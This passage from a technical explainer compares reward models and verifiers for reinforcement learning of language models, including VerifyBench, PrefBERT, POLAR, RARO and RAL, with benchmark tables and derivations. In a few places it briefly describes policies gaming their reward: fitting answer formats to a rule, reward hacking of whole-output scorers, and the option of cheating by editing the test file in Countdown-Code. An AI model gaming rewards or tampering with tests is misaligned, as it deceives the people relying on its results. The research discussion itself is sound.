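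To test whether training the verifier helped, Su and colleagues compared policies trained with different verifiers. On their mathematics test, the policy scored 57.2% with a rule as verifier, 58.8% with an untrained 7-billion-parameter model and 62.5% with the trained one. The 72-billion-parameter teacher gave 62.7%, so its much smaller student was nearly as useful. However, the teacher also graded the test, which may favour policies trained on its verdicts or its student's. Su and colleagues compared its grading with GPT-4o's and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa above 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

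The benefit was smaller in Ma and colleagues' comparison. Qwen3-4B scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, after 120 steps of training with their verifier, and 58.1% after the same training with Math-Verify. On three other sets of tests, the advantage was between 0.4 and 1.5 points. These gains are much smaller than one might expect from the gap between 22.2% and 78.7%. One possible reason is that a policy can learn to write its answers in the form the rule accepts.

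Su and colleagues leave open whether a verifier needs detailed reasoning when it only has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They note that writing out the reasoning had already proved useful for a verifier with access to the answer, and cite the team behind Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5. That team's reward model took about 800,000 training examples for mathematics alone. Su and colleagues' own verifier, which answers in one word, covers many subjects and needed a fifth as many.

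Given the key "93 °C", a good verifier of this kind accepts A, accepts B after converting it from Fahrenheit, and rejects C. It also accepts D, by design. Ma and colleagues extract the short answer from the response and give the verifier only that, so it receives "93 °C" for both A and D. Su and colleagues pass on the last non-empty line. This would remove D's reason if it were in a separate paragraph before the temperature, but D is a single line, so the verifier also receives the words about colder air. It still accepts D because it is instructed to compare the final answer with the reference, and the two match.

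Leaving out the reasoning lets the policy reach the answer in its own way and prevents a persuasive but false argument from affecting the verifier's judgment. Ma and colleagues point out that reward models that score the whole output are prone to reward hacking. But without the reasoning, even a perfectly accurate verifier won't reject D.

### How accurate are verifiers?

VerifyBench, the source of the earlier comparison of judges with and without a reference, also compares different types of verifier. To build it, Yan and colleagues took questions from 41 sources and sorted them by whether the answer was a number, a mathematical expression, a multiple-choice option or text. Twenty-two models wrote 176,000 responses to 8,000 of these questions, and Llama-3.3-70B provisionally marked each response correct or incorrect. At least two annotators then checked each of four responses per question,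 two marked correct and two marked incorrect, and another person settled any disagreement. The final set has 250 questions of each type, each with one right and one wrong response, so guessing scores 50%.

For a harder set, five strong judges marked about 1.45 million responses from 18 models. Yan and colleagues kept the responses on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of them across subjects and sources, and had people mark the sample. After they removed unsuitable items, 1,000 responses remained, of which 291 were right and 709 were wrong. The last row of the table shows the score of a verifier that rejects every response.

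| Verifier | Type | Standard set | Harder set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Verify | Rule | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted judge | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompted judge | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted judge | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Trained verifier | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | Trained verifier | 90.0% | 84.6% |
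| Su and colleagues' 7B model | Trained verifier | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained verifier | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Reject every response | None | 50.0% | 70.9% |

On the standard set, Math-Verify judged 85.6% of numerical answers correctly, but only 55.0% of multiple-choice answers and 51.6% of text answers, little better than guessing. Its higher overall score on the harder set doesn't show that it handles difficult answers well, because a strict rule rejects many responses and most responses in that set are wrong. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, barely higher than rejecting every response would.

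The way Yan and colleagues chose the harder set also puts some models at a disadvantage. At least two of the five judges used to select the set were wrong about each response in it. Qwen3-32B was one of the five, so its fall from 95.8% to 71.8% exaggerates how much worse it would do on difficult answers in general. The paper's text gives 72.4% as the best score on the harder set, but the highest score in its results is 87.9%.

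Training seems to matter most for small verifiers. On the standard set, a prompted Qwen3-4B was slightly more accurate than the trained CompassVerifier-3B. On the harder set, CompassVerifier-3B led by 12 points, and xVerify, with only half a billion parameters, beat GPT-4o. Most of the small verifiers' advantage came from multiple-choice questions, where xVerify-0.5B scored 91.9% and GPT-4o scored 75.4%. Small verifiers are also faster, which is useful because marking a response can take as much computation as writing it.

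With the known answer, a small model did about as well as a much larger one without it. Qwen3-1.7B marked 81.1% of the standard set correctly when given the answer, and Qwen3-235B-A22B marked 80.2% correctly without it. Yan and colleagues also tested six trained reward models that work without references, giving them the right and the wrong response to each question. Even the best picked the right one only 78.0% of the time. One general reward model scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a common test of preferences, but only 63.5% on this test. Recognising the kind of response people prefer is evidently of limited help in finding the correct one.

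Even strong judges that were given the reference answer repeatedly made certain errors. Many rejected a list of values because it was in a different order, or an expression because the policy had not simplified it. GPT-4o judged 96.9% of integer answers correctly but only 78.1% of equations. In training, such mistakes deny the policy reward for correct work. In Yan and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, more accurate verifiers generally produced better policies.

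VerifyBench doesn't test for D's fault. Yan and colleagues left out proofs and open-ended questions, and their annotators judged whether each response was correct by comparing it with a known answer. So a verifier could score above 95% and still accept every response that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason.

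## Can a reward model learn to measure how close a response comes to a reference?

A verifier needs a known answer to check against. Explanations, summaries and letters can be good in many ways, so their reward has to be a matter of degree. If a query comes with an example of a good response, a reward model can score other responses by how close they come to that example. It is hard to know which differences matter. In the boiling-water example, D's wording is much closer to the reference than B's, yet B is the better response.

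### Predicting a rating

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained PrefBERT, a small reward model with 150 million parameters, on about 19,000 examples. Each example contains a reference, a response and a 1-to-5 rating of the response's quality compared with the reference. PrefBERT starts from ModernBERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector instead of continuing it.

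PrefBERT reads the reference and the response as one text, with a separator between them. If h is the resulting vector, the predicted score is

r̂ = σ( w·h + b )

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The rating s becomes a target between 0 and 1, r = (s − 1)/4, and the loss is the squared error, (r̂ − r)². A rating of 4 gives a target of 0.75. If PrefBERT predicts 0.55, the loss is 0.04 and training pushes the prediction up. A score of 0.75 should correspond to 4 out of 5 on any query.

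PrefBERT never receives the query, so it can infer what the user asked for only from the reference. If the query asks for a two-sentence explanation, the only sign of this is that the reference is two sentences long.

To test PrefBERT as a reward, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train two small policies on about 29,500 queries. The queries came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, a set of general instructions, and a set of instructions that language models wrote to fit existing documents. They also trained the same policies with GRM-Llama-3B, a reference-free reward model 20 times the size of PrefBERT. GPT-4 then rated responses to 3,346 test queries, and four of the paper's authors rated responses to 150 of them without knowing which model wrote each one. The table gives the results for the larger policy, Qwen2.5-3B.

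| Reward in training | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 words |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 words |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 words |

GPT-4 rated the policies trained with PrefBERT and GRM-Llama-3B about equally, but people much preferred the one trained with PrefBERT. The GRM-Llama-3B policy had learned to write long responses, which were already reaching the 1,024-token limit by step 60 of training. Scoring responses against a reference of ordinary length probably discourages this. Training with two untrained measures of similarity to the reference did not inflate length either, but GPT-4 rated the policy lower afterward than before.

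PrefBERT encouraged Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The share of responses that used it rose from 29% to 81%. The annotators often found these responses easier to read, so the change may be an improvement, but the formatting may also be a surface feature that PrefBERT overvalues.

The human results call for some caution. PrefBERT's average of 51.0% is lower than its score on any of the three data sets (55% to 60%), which is impossible, so at least one of the figures is wrong. If the separate scores are right, the 51.0% understates PrefBERT's advantage.

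### From the best policy back to the reward

Ratings are expensive to collect, and each set reflects a particular idea of quality. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), a reward model meant to learn most of what it needs without ratings.

Their argument starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning, the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For any reward r, mathematicians can write down the policy that maximises it:

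π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy π* takes the initial policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the results add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a query, so it doesn't affect which response is better. The rest is a log density ratio, which measures how much more often the best policy would give this response than the initial policy does. Suppose β is 0.1 and the best policy would give A 20 times as often as the initial policy, but C only one-twentieth as often. Without the shared term, A's reward is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, and C's is about −0.3.

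Any target policy therefore implies a reward, even if nobody has written down what makes its responses good. If the target is a physics teacher, a response earns a high reward when the teacher is much more likely to give it than the initial policy is.

Nobody can compute this ratio for a teacher, because nobody knows the probability that the teacher would give each possible response. Developers do have the reference, which is a single sample from the target. Dou and colleagues therefore replace the ratio with a learned score, r(x, reference, y), that estimates how similar the policy that produced the reference is to the one that produced the response. The formula motivates this step but does not prove that it works. For example, the true ratio depends on π₀, which the learned score does not take as an input.

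### Pre-training on responses from the same model

POLAR first learns to recognise when the same language model has written two texts. The training data come from a pool of 184 models, counting 78 snapshots of one model taken at different points in its training. To make an example, Dou and colleagues:

1. take the opening of a text, up to 1,024 tokens long;
2. choose two models at random from the pool;
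3. have the first model write two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and the second write one, b;
4. use a₁ as the reference and train POLAR to score a₂ above b.

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reference as an extra input:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

This loss does not take quality into account. Suppose a weak model wrote responses C and D, and a stronger model wrote A, the only correct response of the three. When C is the reference, the loss is lower if the reward model scores D above A.

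The loss does have a connection to the density ratio. Suppose that the reference were enough to identify the model that wrote it, and call that model's probabilities π_A. Let q be the average probabilities of the other models in the pool. Given two continuations, y and y′, one from each side, the odds that y is the one from π_A are

[ π_A(y|x) / q(y|x) ] ÷ [ π_A(y′|x) / q(y′|x) ]

The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the logarithm of these odds, which happens when each score is log( π_A / q ) plus a constant. This score has the same form as the ideal reward, except that the other models in the pool replace the initial policy. One reference rarely identifies a model with certainty, so the learned score only roughly matches this ratio.

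Since the labels are free, only the cost of generating and processing the data limits its amount. The larger POLAR model has 7 billion parameters and trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took 912 GPUs 175 hours. In tests with five smaller models, each doubling in size lowered the loss by about 3%. The loss measures how well a reward model recognises texts written by the same model, so this improvement doesn't show that larger reward models are better at judging those texts.

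### Fine-tuning on human rankings

To teach POLAR which similarities people care about, Dou and colleagues had company staff rank three responses to each of 150,000 queries. The best response y₁ serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best, y₂, above the worst, y₃:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁, y₂) − r(x, y₁, y₃) )

Suppose a ranker puts A first, B second and D third. Before fine-tuning, POLAR might score B at −2.0 and D at −1.5, because D begins with the same words as A. The gap is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. If fine-tuning changes the scores to −1.5 for B and −3.5 for D, the loss falls to 0.13. Many examples like this could train POLAR to give the stated cause more weight than the opening words.

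The paper gives two accounts of where the three responses come from. In the main text, one policy writes all three. In the appendix, most queries already had two responses from public preference data, and the researchers added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 or a DeepSeek model. If the appendix is right, the reference probably often came from a stronger model than the other two responses did.

POLAR learned from 150,000 labelled examples, far fewer than the 15 million preference pairs used to train WorldPM-72B. But Dou and colleagues report that the Skywork reward models in their comparison learned from 80,000 pairs, about half as many examples as POLAR. Their claim that POLAR needs far fewer labelled examples than rivals, which they say use tens of millions, therefore doesn't hold for every model they compare.

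The input to POLAR is the query and the reference, a separator, then the query again and the response. In an example from the model's documentation, *POLAR-7B*, the query asks for the capital of China and the reference is "Beijing." The response "Shanghai." scores −11.03, while "Beijing." scores −0.57, so even an exact match can score slightly below zero.

POLAR's developers call it a policy discriminator, but it stays fixed while the policy trains. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) instead refits its discriminator, because a fixed one can reward outdated cues.

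### How much the form of the reference matters

The developers published POLAR-7B's scores for answers to the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". They used a short reference in the paper and, in the code repository (InternLM's *POLAR*), a longer one that spells out the count.

| Response | Score with the short reference | Score with the longer reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States that there are 3, without counting | 0.69 | −6.71 |
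| Spells out the word, counts 3 and answers 3 | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2 but answers 3 | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| States that there are 2, without counting | −9.52 | −10.82 |

With either reference, POLAR scores the two sound responses above the two faulty ones. One of the faulty responses counts 2 but answers 3, the same fault that answer-only verifiers accept in D.

The scores also depend heavily on form. A plain "3" is correct whichever reference is used, but its score drops by more than seven points with the longer reference, which shows the count. It then scores only 0.4 points higher than the response with the false count, so POLAR seems to penalize a missing explanation almost as much as a wrong one. This may suit users who want the count spelled out, but the query did not ask for it.

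POLAR can give a response a low score even when its wording is close to the reference. When the query asked for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*, a near copy of the reference that replaced the giant sandworms with dark wizards scored −7.71, lower than a completely different joke, which scored −6.92. POLAR's developers chose these examples, so the examples illustrate what it can do but not how often it does it.

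### Testing POLAR on ranked responses

RMB is a benchmark of 3,162 queries, each with several ranked responses. Dou and colleagues gave POLAR the top-ranked response as the reference and tested whether it scored the second-ranked response above the third. POLAR was fine-tuned on the same form of task, which gives it an advantage over reward models trained differently. To make the comparison fairer, Dou and colleagues tested rival reward models with and without the reference. The table gives the average pairwise accuracy where they report it for both settings.

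| Reward model | Without the reference | With the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| POLAR-1.8B | – | 74.0% |
| POLAR-7B | – | 76.3% |

Adding the reference made both ordinary reward models less accurate on average. InternLM2's accuracy fell in nine of the 12 task categories and Skywork's in eight. VerifyBench showed that a reference usually helps prompted judges, but those judges can follow an instruction to compare two texts. An ordinary reward model has learned to score normal conversations, and a query that already contains a good response is unlike anything in its training data.

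The prompt's wording may have worsened the result. It labeled the reference a "desired output" and then called for the assistant's "own unique response". A reward model that applied this wording literally might score a response lower for being too close to the reference. The result shows that adding a reference to the prompt is unreliable, but a different prompt might have worked better.

POLAR's lead varies widely by task. The paper's abstract highlights POLAR-7B's gains over earlier reward models, from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and technology questions and from 57.9% to 85.5% on creative writing. But InternLM2-Reward-20B reached 60.7% and 60.5% on these tasks when given the reference, which reduces the gains to about 20 and 25 points. Across all categories, POLAR-7B is about four points ahead of Skywork.

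The smaller POLAR-1.8B scores below Skywork on harmlessness (74.2% against 76.1%) and on standard language-processing tasks (68.5% against 71.3%), and below InternLM2 on role-playing (70.6% against 75.0%). It may do worse on harmlessness because what counts as harmful changes little from query to query, so a separate reference for each adds little information. Some categories may also have very few test questions. Nearly all the reasoning scores are multiples of one-thirteenth, which suggests that category has only about 13.

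### Testing POLAR as a reward

For reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues collected 1.25 million queries and had GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models write the references. They trained four policies with POLAR and with each of five other reward models, then averaged each policy's scores on 20 benchmarks. The results for the other five come from runs without the references, where they did better. WorldPM-72B was the best of the five for all four policies. For three of the policies, the researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same references.

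| Policy | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | – | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR produced the best policy in every row, even at 1.8 billion parameters, one-fortieth the size of WorldPM-72B. The gains varied widely between benchmarks, however. About half of InternLM3-8B's total gain with POLAR-7B came from three tests of general chat (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench) in which language models judge the responses. The average gain in mathematics was only two points. The references came from leading chat models, so a policy that learns to resemble them may also pick up a style that the judges score highly.

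The comparison with WorldPM-72B also reflects more than the quality of the two reward models, because POLAR had access to 1.25 million responses from stronger language models during reinforcement learning and WorldPM-72B did not. Those responses were not enough on their own, since supervised fine-tuning on them slightly lowered the average for two policies and raised it by 1.3 points for the third.

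But the supervised training may not have been a strong baseline, and a better training recipe might close some of the gap. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AlpacaEval from 37.0 to 56.4 but cut its score on WildBench from 24.3 to 2.8. That drop is so large that something may have gone wrong. Supervised fine-tuning did beat POLAR-7B for all three policies on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test.

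### What the reference and the pre-training each add

Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR reads a reference and has had the extra pre-training. To separate the effects of these two features, Dou and colleagues made versions that lacked one or both and fine-tuned them on the same human rankings. They then used each version to train InternLM3-8B, which scored 56.49 before this training.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy, 1.8B | Policy's average score, 1.8B | Pairwise accuracy, 7B | Policy's average score, 7B |
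| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reference, no pre-training | 63.3% | 57.60 | 70.8% | 59.73 |
| Reference, no pre-training | 72.6% | 59.45 | 76.5% | 60.76 |
| Reference and pre-training (POLAR) | 74.0% | 62.60 | 76.3% | 63.18 |

The reference raised pairwise accuracy by nine points in the smaller model and nearly six in the larger one. Ordinary reward models lost accuracy when given a reference, so the gain evidently depends on training the model to use it. This training needs only the human rankings and a short fine-tuning run.

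Pre-training barely changed POLAR's pairwise accuracy, but it made POLAR a much better reward for training a policy. It raised the policy's average score by 3.2 points with the 1.8B reward model and 2.4 points with the 7B one, more than the reference did in either case. The 7B model without pre-training had higher pairwise accuracy than POLAR-1.8B, but the policy trained with it averaged 60.76, compared with 62.60 for the policy trained with POLAR-1.8B.

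The two sizes of POLAR show a similar pattern. Their pairwise accuracy differs by only 2.3 points, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.6 points higher when trained with POLAR-7B than with POLAR-1.8B. For InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the gain from using the larger reward model was only about half a point.

This is less encouraging for pairwise tests than *LegalRewardBench*, where pairwise accuracy and best-of-4 results gave almost the same rankings. Best-of-4 is a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Pre-training on responses from 184 models may help POLAR score responses unlike those in the human rankings, but the experiments do not show why pre-training helps.

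They also cover only one policy, InternLM3-8B. The 78 snapshots in the pre-training pool all come from a close relative, InternLM3-8B-base, so POLAR was pre-trained on a great deal of text from the policy's own family. Pre-training may therefore add less for other policies. POLAR also did well with the Llama and Qwen policies, but the researchers did not separate the effects of pre-training and the reference for those.

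### Later use, and references from other queries

InternLM later used POLAR to train Qwen3-8B, a stronger policy that reasons before it answers, with references from a public set of DeepSeek-R1 responses. Scores rose on all 18 benchmarks. The gains were again largest in chat, where the WildBench score rose from 58.4 to 72.1, and small in contest mathematics, where the 2025 AIME score rose from 67.5 to 68.7. The gain was also large on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, where the score rose from 83.7 to 93.0. InternLM also developed POLAR, so this is not an independent replication, and the test included no rival reward model for comparison.

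Closeness to a reference can also be one part of a larger reward. *EAPO* (2026), a method for training policies on open-ended questions, combines four scores. One comes from a reranker, a model that search engines use to judge how relevant a document is to a query. *EAPO* gives it the reference as the query and the response as the document. The other three scores cover format, word overlap with the reference, and a judge's view of the policy's reasoning. With a reranker, developers don't have to train a new reward model, but relevance is a looser standard than quality, since a false explanation of boiling is still relevant to a true one.

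POLAR uses only one reference for each query. Dou and colleagues expect that using several references would make the reward less erratic on open-ended tasks, where one reference covers only a few of the ways to respond well.

They also report early signs, without figures, that POLAR still scores correct responses higher when the reference is borrowed from a different query that calls for similar reasoning. If this result holds up, references would be much easier to obtain, but it would also mean that POLAR relies partly on its own knowledge of what is correct. For example, a reference about the boiling point at 3,000 m might show what a good explanation looks like, but it would not contain the temperature at 2,000 m.

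## Can expert answers alone train a reward model, with the policy's own outputs as the bad examples?

PrefBERT and POLAR learned from ratings or rankings of responses. Adversarial training needs neither, because its discriminator learns only to distinguish the references from the policy's current responses. The discriminator's output is the policy's reward.

Using the policy's own outputs as the bad examples mislabels its good responses. A discriminator can also tell expert answers from the policy's by length or formatting, without learning anything about correctness. Research groups disagree on whether it can learn more than these cues and so train a policy to answer correctly.

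### From demonstrations to a reward

The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make an expert's behaviour close to optimal. As Yu and colleagues explain, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward that gives every action the same score fits any behaviour, so it doesn't explain the expert's choices. One remedy is to assume that experts choose a course of action with probability proportional to e^(total reward), and then find the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. This requires summing e^(total reward) over every possible course of action, which is feasible only in small problems.

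Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) (Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, 2016) trains a policy and a discriminator against each other, alternating between the two.

A 2017 successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), scores single actions because judging whole sequences made training noisy. It also structures the discriminator so that researchers can extract a reward from it after training. For a language model, the expert's behaviour is a set of reference responses, or just the answers they contain.

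### What an ideal discriminator would output

With unlimited data and capacity, the discriminator's output would depend only on how often the experts and the policy give each response:

D*(x, y) = p_ref(y|x) / ( p_ref(y|x) + p_policy(y|x) )

Suppose physics teachers give response A to the boiling-water query 30% of the time and the policy gives it 10% of the time. In an even mix of the teachers' and the policy's responses, three out of four copies of A come from teachers, so A scores 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If teachers give B 2% of the time and the policy gives it 8% of the time, B scores only 0.2, although it is correct. C scores 0 if teachers never give it. A response that both give equally often scores 0.5, whether it is right or wrong.

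The score therefore shows whether the policy gives a response more or less often than the experts do. It favours correct responses only to the extent that experts give them more often than the policy does.

The discriminator also has to keep training. If it stopped at the scores above, the policy would earn the most by giving A every time. An updated discriminator would then lower A's score to 0.3 / 1.3, or about 0.23, and the policy would gain by giving other expert responses more often. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, show what this process aims at when the reward is the discriminator's probability. With an ideal discriminator, the policy's average reward on a query works out as

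½ − ¼ Σ ( p_ref − p_policy )² / ( p_ref + p_policy )

where the sum runs over all responses. The average peaks at 0.5, when the policy gives every response exactly as often as the experts do.

In practice, each query usually has one reference, which provides almost no evidence of how often experts would give other responses. The discriminator therefore has to generalise from other queries, and it may first learn whichever differences between the references and the policy's outputs are easiest to detect.

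### RARO: a reward that makes expert answers probable

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the idea to policies that reason before they answer. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses references that contain only answers. Many chains of reasoning could lead to the same answer, so the probability of a reference is a sum over all of them, which is infeasible to compute. RARO instead searches for a reward whose best policy would make the expert answers as probable as possible.

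They start from the formula for the best policy that also underlies POLAR. Under that formula, the log-probability of an expert answer is log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). The reward model's weights affect the last two terms, and the gradient of the average log-probability is

(1/β) · ( E_expert[ ∇r(x, y) ] − E_policy[ ∇r(x, y′) ] )

The first term raises the reward of expert answers, and the second, which comes from Z, lowers the reward of the policy's answers. Without the second term, training could raise the reward of all answers equally, which would not make the expert answers more probable. When the policy answers exactly as the experts do, the two terms cancel. Strictly, the second term should average over answers from the best policy for the current reward, but RARO approximates this with answers from the current policy.

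The reward for an answer is the probability that a critic, a trained language model, labels it as the expert's. With this reward, training the critic by gradient is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one. The critic can therefore reason at length before choosing a label, and GRPO can train both the critic and the policy.

### Comparing pairs, with ties

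Training was unstable when the critic judged one answer at a time. With no second answer for comparison, its verdicts became nearly random as the policy improved, which made the policy's reward very noisy. RARO therefore shows the critic the expert's answer and the policy's answer together, without saying which is which. The critic picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
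| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The tie rewards in the table are for the mathematical tasks. A critic that is 70% sure which answer is the expert's expects a reward of 0.7 for picking it, which is more than it would get for declaring a tie. If it is only 52% sure, it does better to declare a tie, and the policy then gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, changing the critic's tie reward between 0.52 and 0.60, or the policy's between 0.2 and 0.6, moved accuracy by less than two points.

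For the boiling-water query, a good critic would declare a tie between A and the reference. When it compares D with the reference, it has to choose between "the air is colder" and "air pressure is lower". Since neither answer is labeled as the reference, choosing correctly requires some knowledge of physics.

RARO uses the same language model, with different prompts, as both the policy and the critic. This saves memory and may let training on each task improve the other. RARO also draws half of the critic's training pairs from a replay buffer, which stores all earlier pairs. Without the buffer, the policy cycled through a few kinds of answer that the critic could no longer recognise. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output ties by default.

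Cai and colleagues removed one feature at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy on DeepMath |
| --- | --- |
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
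| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

The test has 635 problems, and each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. The replay buffer and the critic's reasoning probably help, but the gain from sharing one model could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers gave 35.7%, so RARO had no advantage over it without the buffer or the critic's reasoning.

### How close RARO comes to a verifier

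Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models that had no earlier training in long reasoning. In Countdown, the policy must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the references. For DeepMath, the references are only the final answers, because Cai and colleagues discarded the data set's example reasoning. For poetry, the references are about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a short request for each. The last column of the table gives the result of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

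| Task and policy size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | With a verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B (wins against the original poem) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

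On Countdown, the gap to the verifier is small enough to be due to chance. The policy also learned to search, trying one combination after another and rejecting those that came out too high or too low, although none of the references contained such a search. It reached 61.3% with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the limit.

On DeepMath the gap is between seven and ten points, and it does not shrink steadily as the policy grows. Cai and colleagues point out that a Countdown answer is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. The tie rewards may add to the difficulty. A right answer normally ties with the reference and earns 0.6, but a wrong answer earns the same whenever the critic can't tell whether it or the reference is right.

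DeepMath is also an easy test of learning from expert answers, because its references give the correct final answers. A critic that can recognise when two final answers are the same can already do much of what a verifier does.

Poems can't be checked against a correct answer, so GPT-5 compared them with the originals. It preferred the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem for 25.0% of 256 requests, where equal quality would give about 50%. RARO's lead over fine-tuning is large, but GPT-5 was the only judge. Training was also less steady on poetry. The rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated, as did the quality of the poems, though the trend was upward.

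After training, the critic can rank the policy's own answers without seeing a reference. In a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, its choices raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. So the critic had learned something about which answers are right, not just how to recognise a match.

Each RARO training step took 15% longer than a step with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to judge answers before it is useful.

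### RAL: a separate judge that scores one answer

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that a simpler method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), can match a verifier. The judge in RAL is a separate language model, which can be much larger than the policy. It reads the query and one answer, without the policy's reasoning, and outputs A for a reference or B for a policy's answer. The probability of A is the policy's only reward. The judge trains with cross-entropy loss on references and fresh answers from the policy, and the policy trains with GRPO. Answers in the wrong format score 0, and the judge never trains on them.

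RAL's judge scores one answer at a time, as the unstable version of RARO's critic did. It still works, possibly because it gives a graded score instead of a verdict of 0 or 1. RARO's critic gave 0 or 1 at random to an answer that seemed equally likely to come from the expert or the policy. RAL's judge would give that answer 0.5 every time, and a slightly better one 0.55.

A judge can also learn too fast. If it gives every answer from the policy a score near zero, the differences between the scores are a poor measure of quality, but GRPO still magnifies them when it divides by the scores' standard deviation. RAL therefore has an update gate. Before each judge update, it measures how often the judge classifies the current batch correctly and adds the result to a running average. After a warm-up period, it skips the update if the average is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication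 and 75% for the other tasks. It never skips more than 20 updates in a row for multiplication, or 50 for the others, so that the judge does not fall too far behind the policy.

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers, using the checker only to measure results:

- **Multiplication:** the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers.
- **Countdown-Code:** the policy writes an arithmetic expression into a small Python program so that three or four given numbers make a target. It could also cheat by editing the file that tests the program.
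- **SMILES-to-formula:** the policy reads a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, and gives its formula. For ethanol, "CCO" becomes C2H6O, so the policy has to work out the hydrogen atoms.

All the models come from the Qwen3 family. The table gives each task's score out of 1, with the size of the judge in brackets.

| Task and policy size | Supervised fine-tuning | RAL, smallest judge | RAL, largest judge | With a verifier |
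| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.005 | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.949 (4B) | 0.938 |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 0.449 | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.858 |
| SMILES-to-formula, 8B | 0.945 | 0.773 (8B) | 0.816 (32B) | 0.679 |

The largest judge did better than the smallest on every task. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with the smaller judges stopped improving or got worse, while the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the one trained with the verifier, and the policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook it within 4,000 steps. RAL's leads over the verifier on the first two tasks are within the margin of error, so RAL is best described as matching the verifier there. RAL also trained for longer than the verifier runs, which slightly favours it because each score is the best from any of a run's regular tests.

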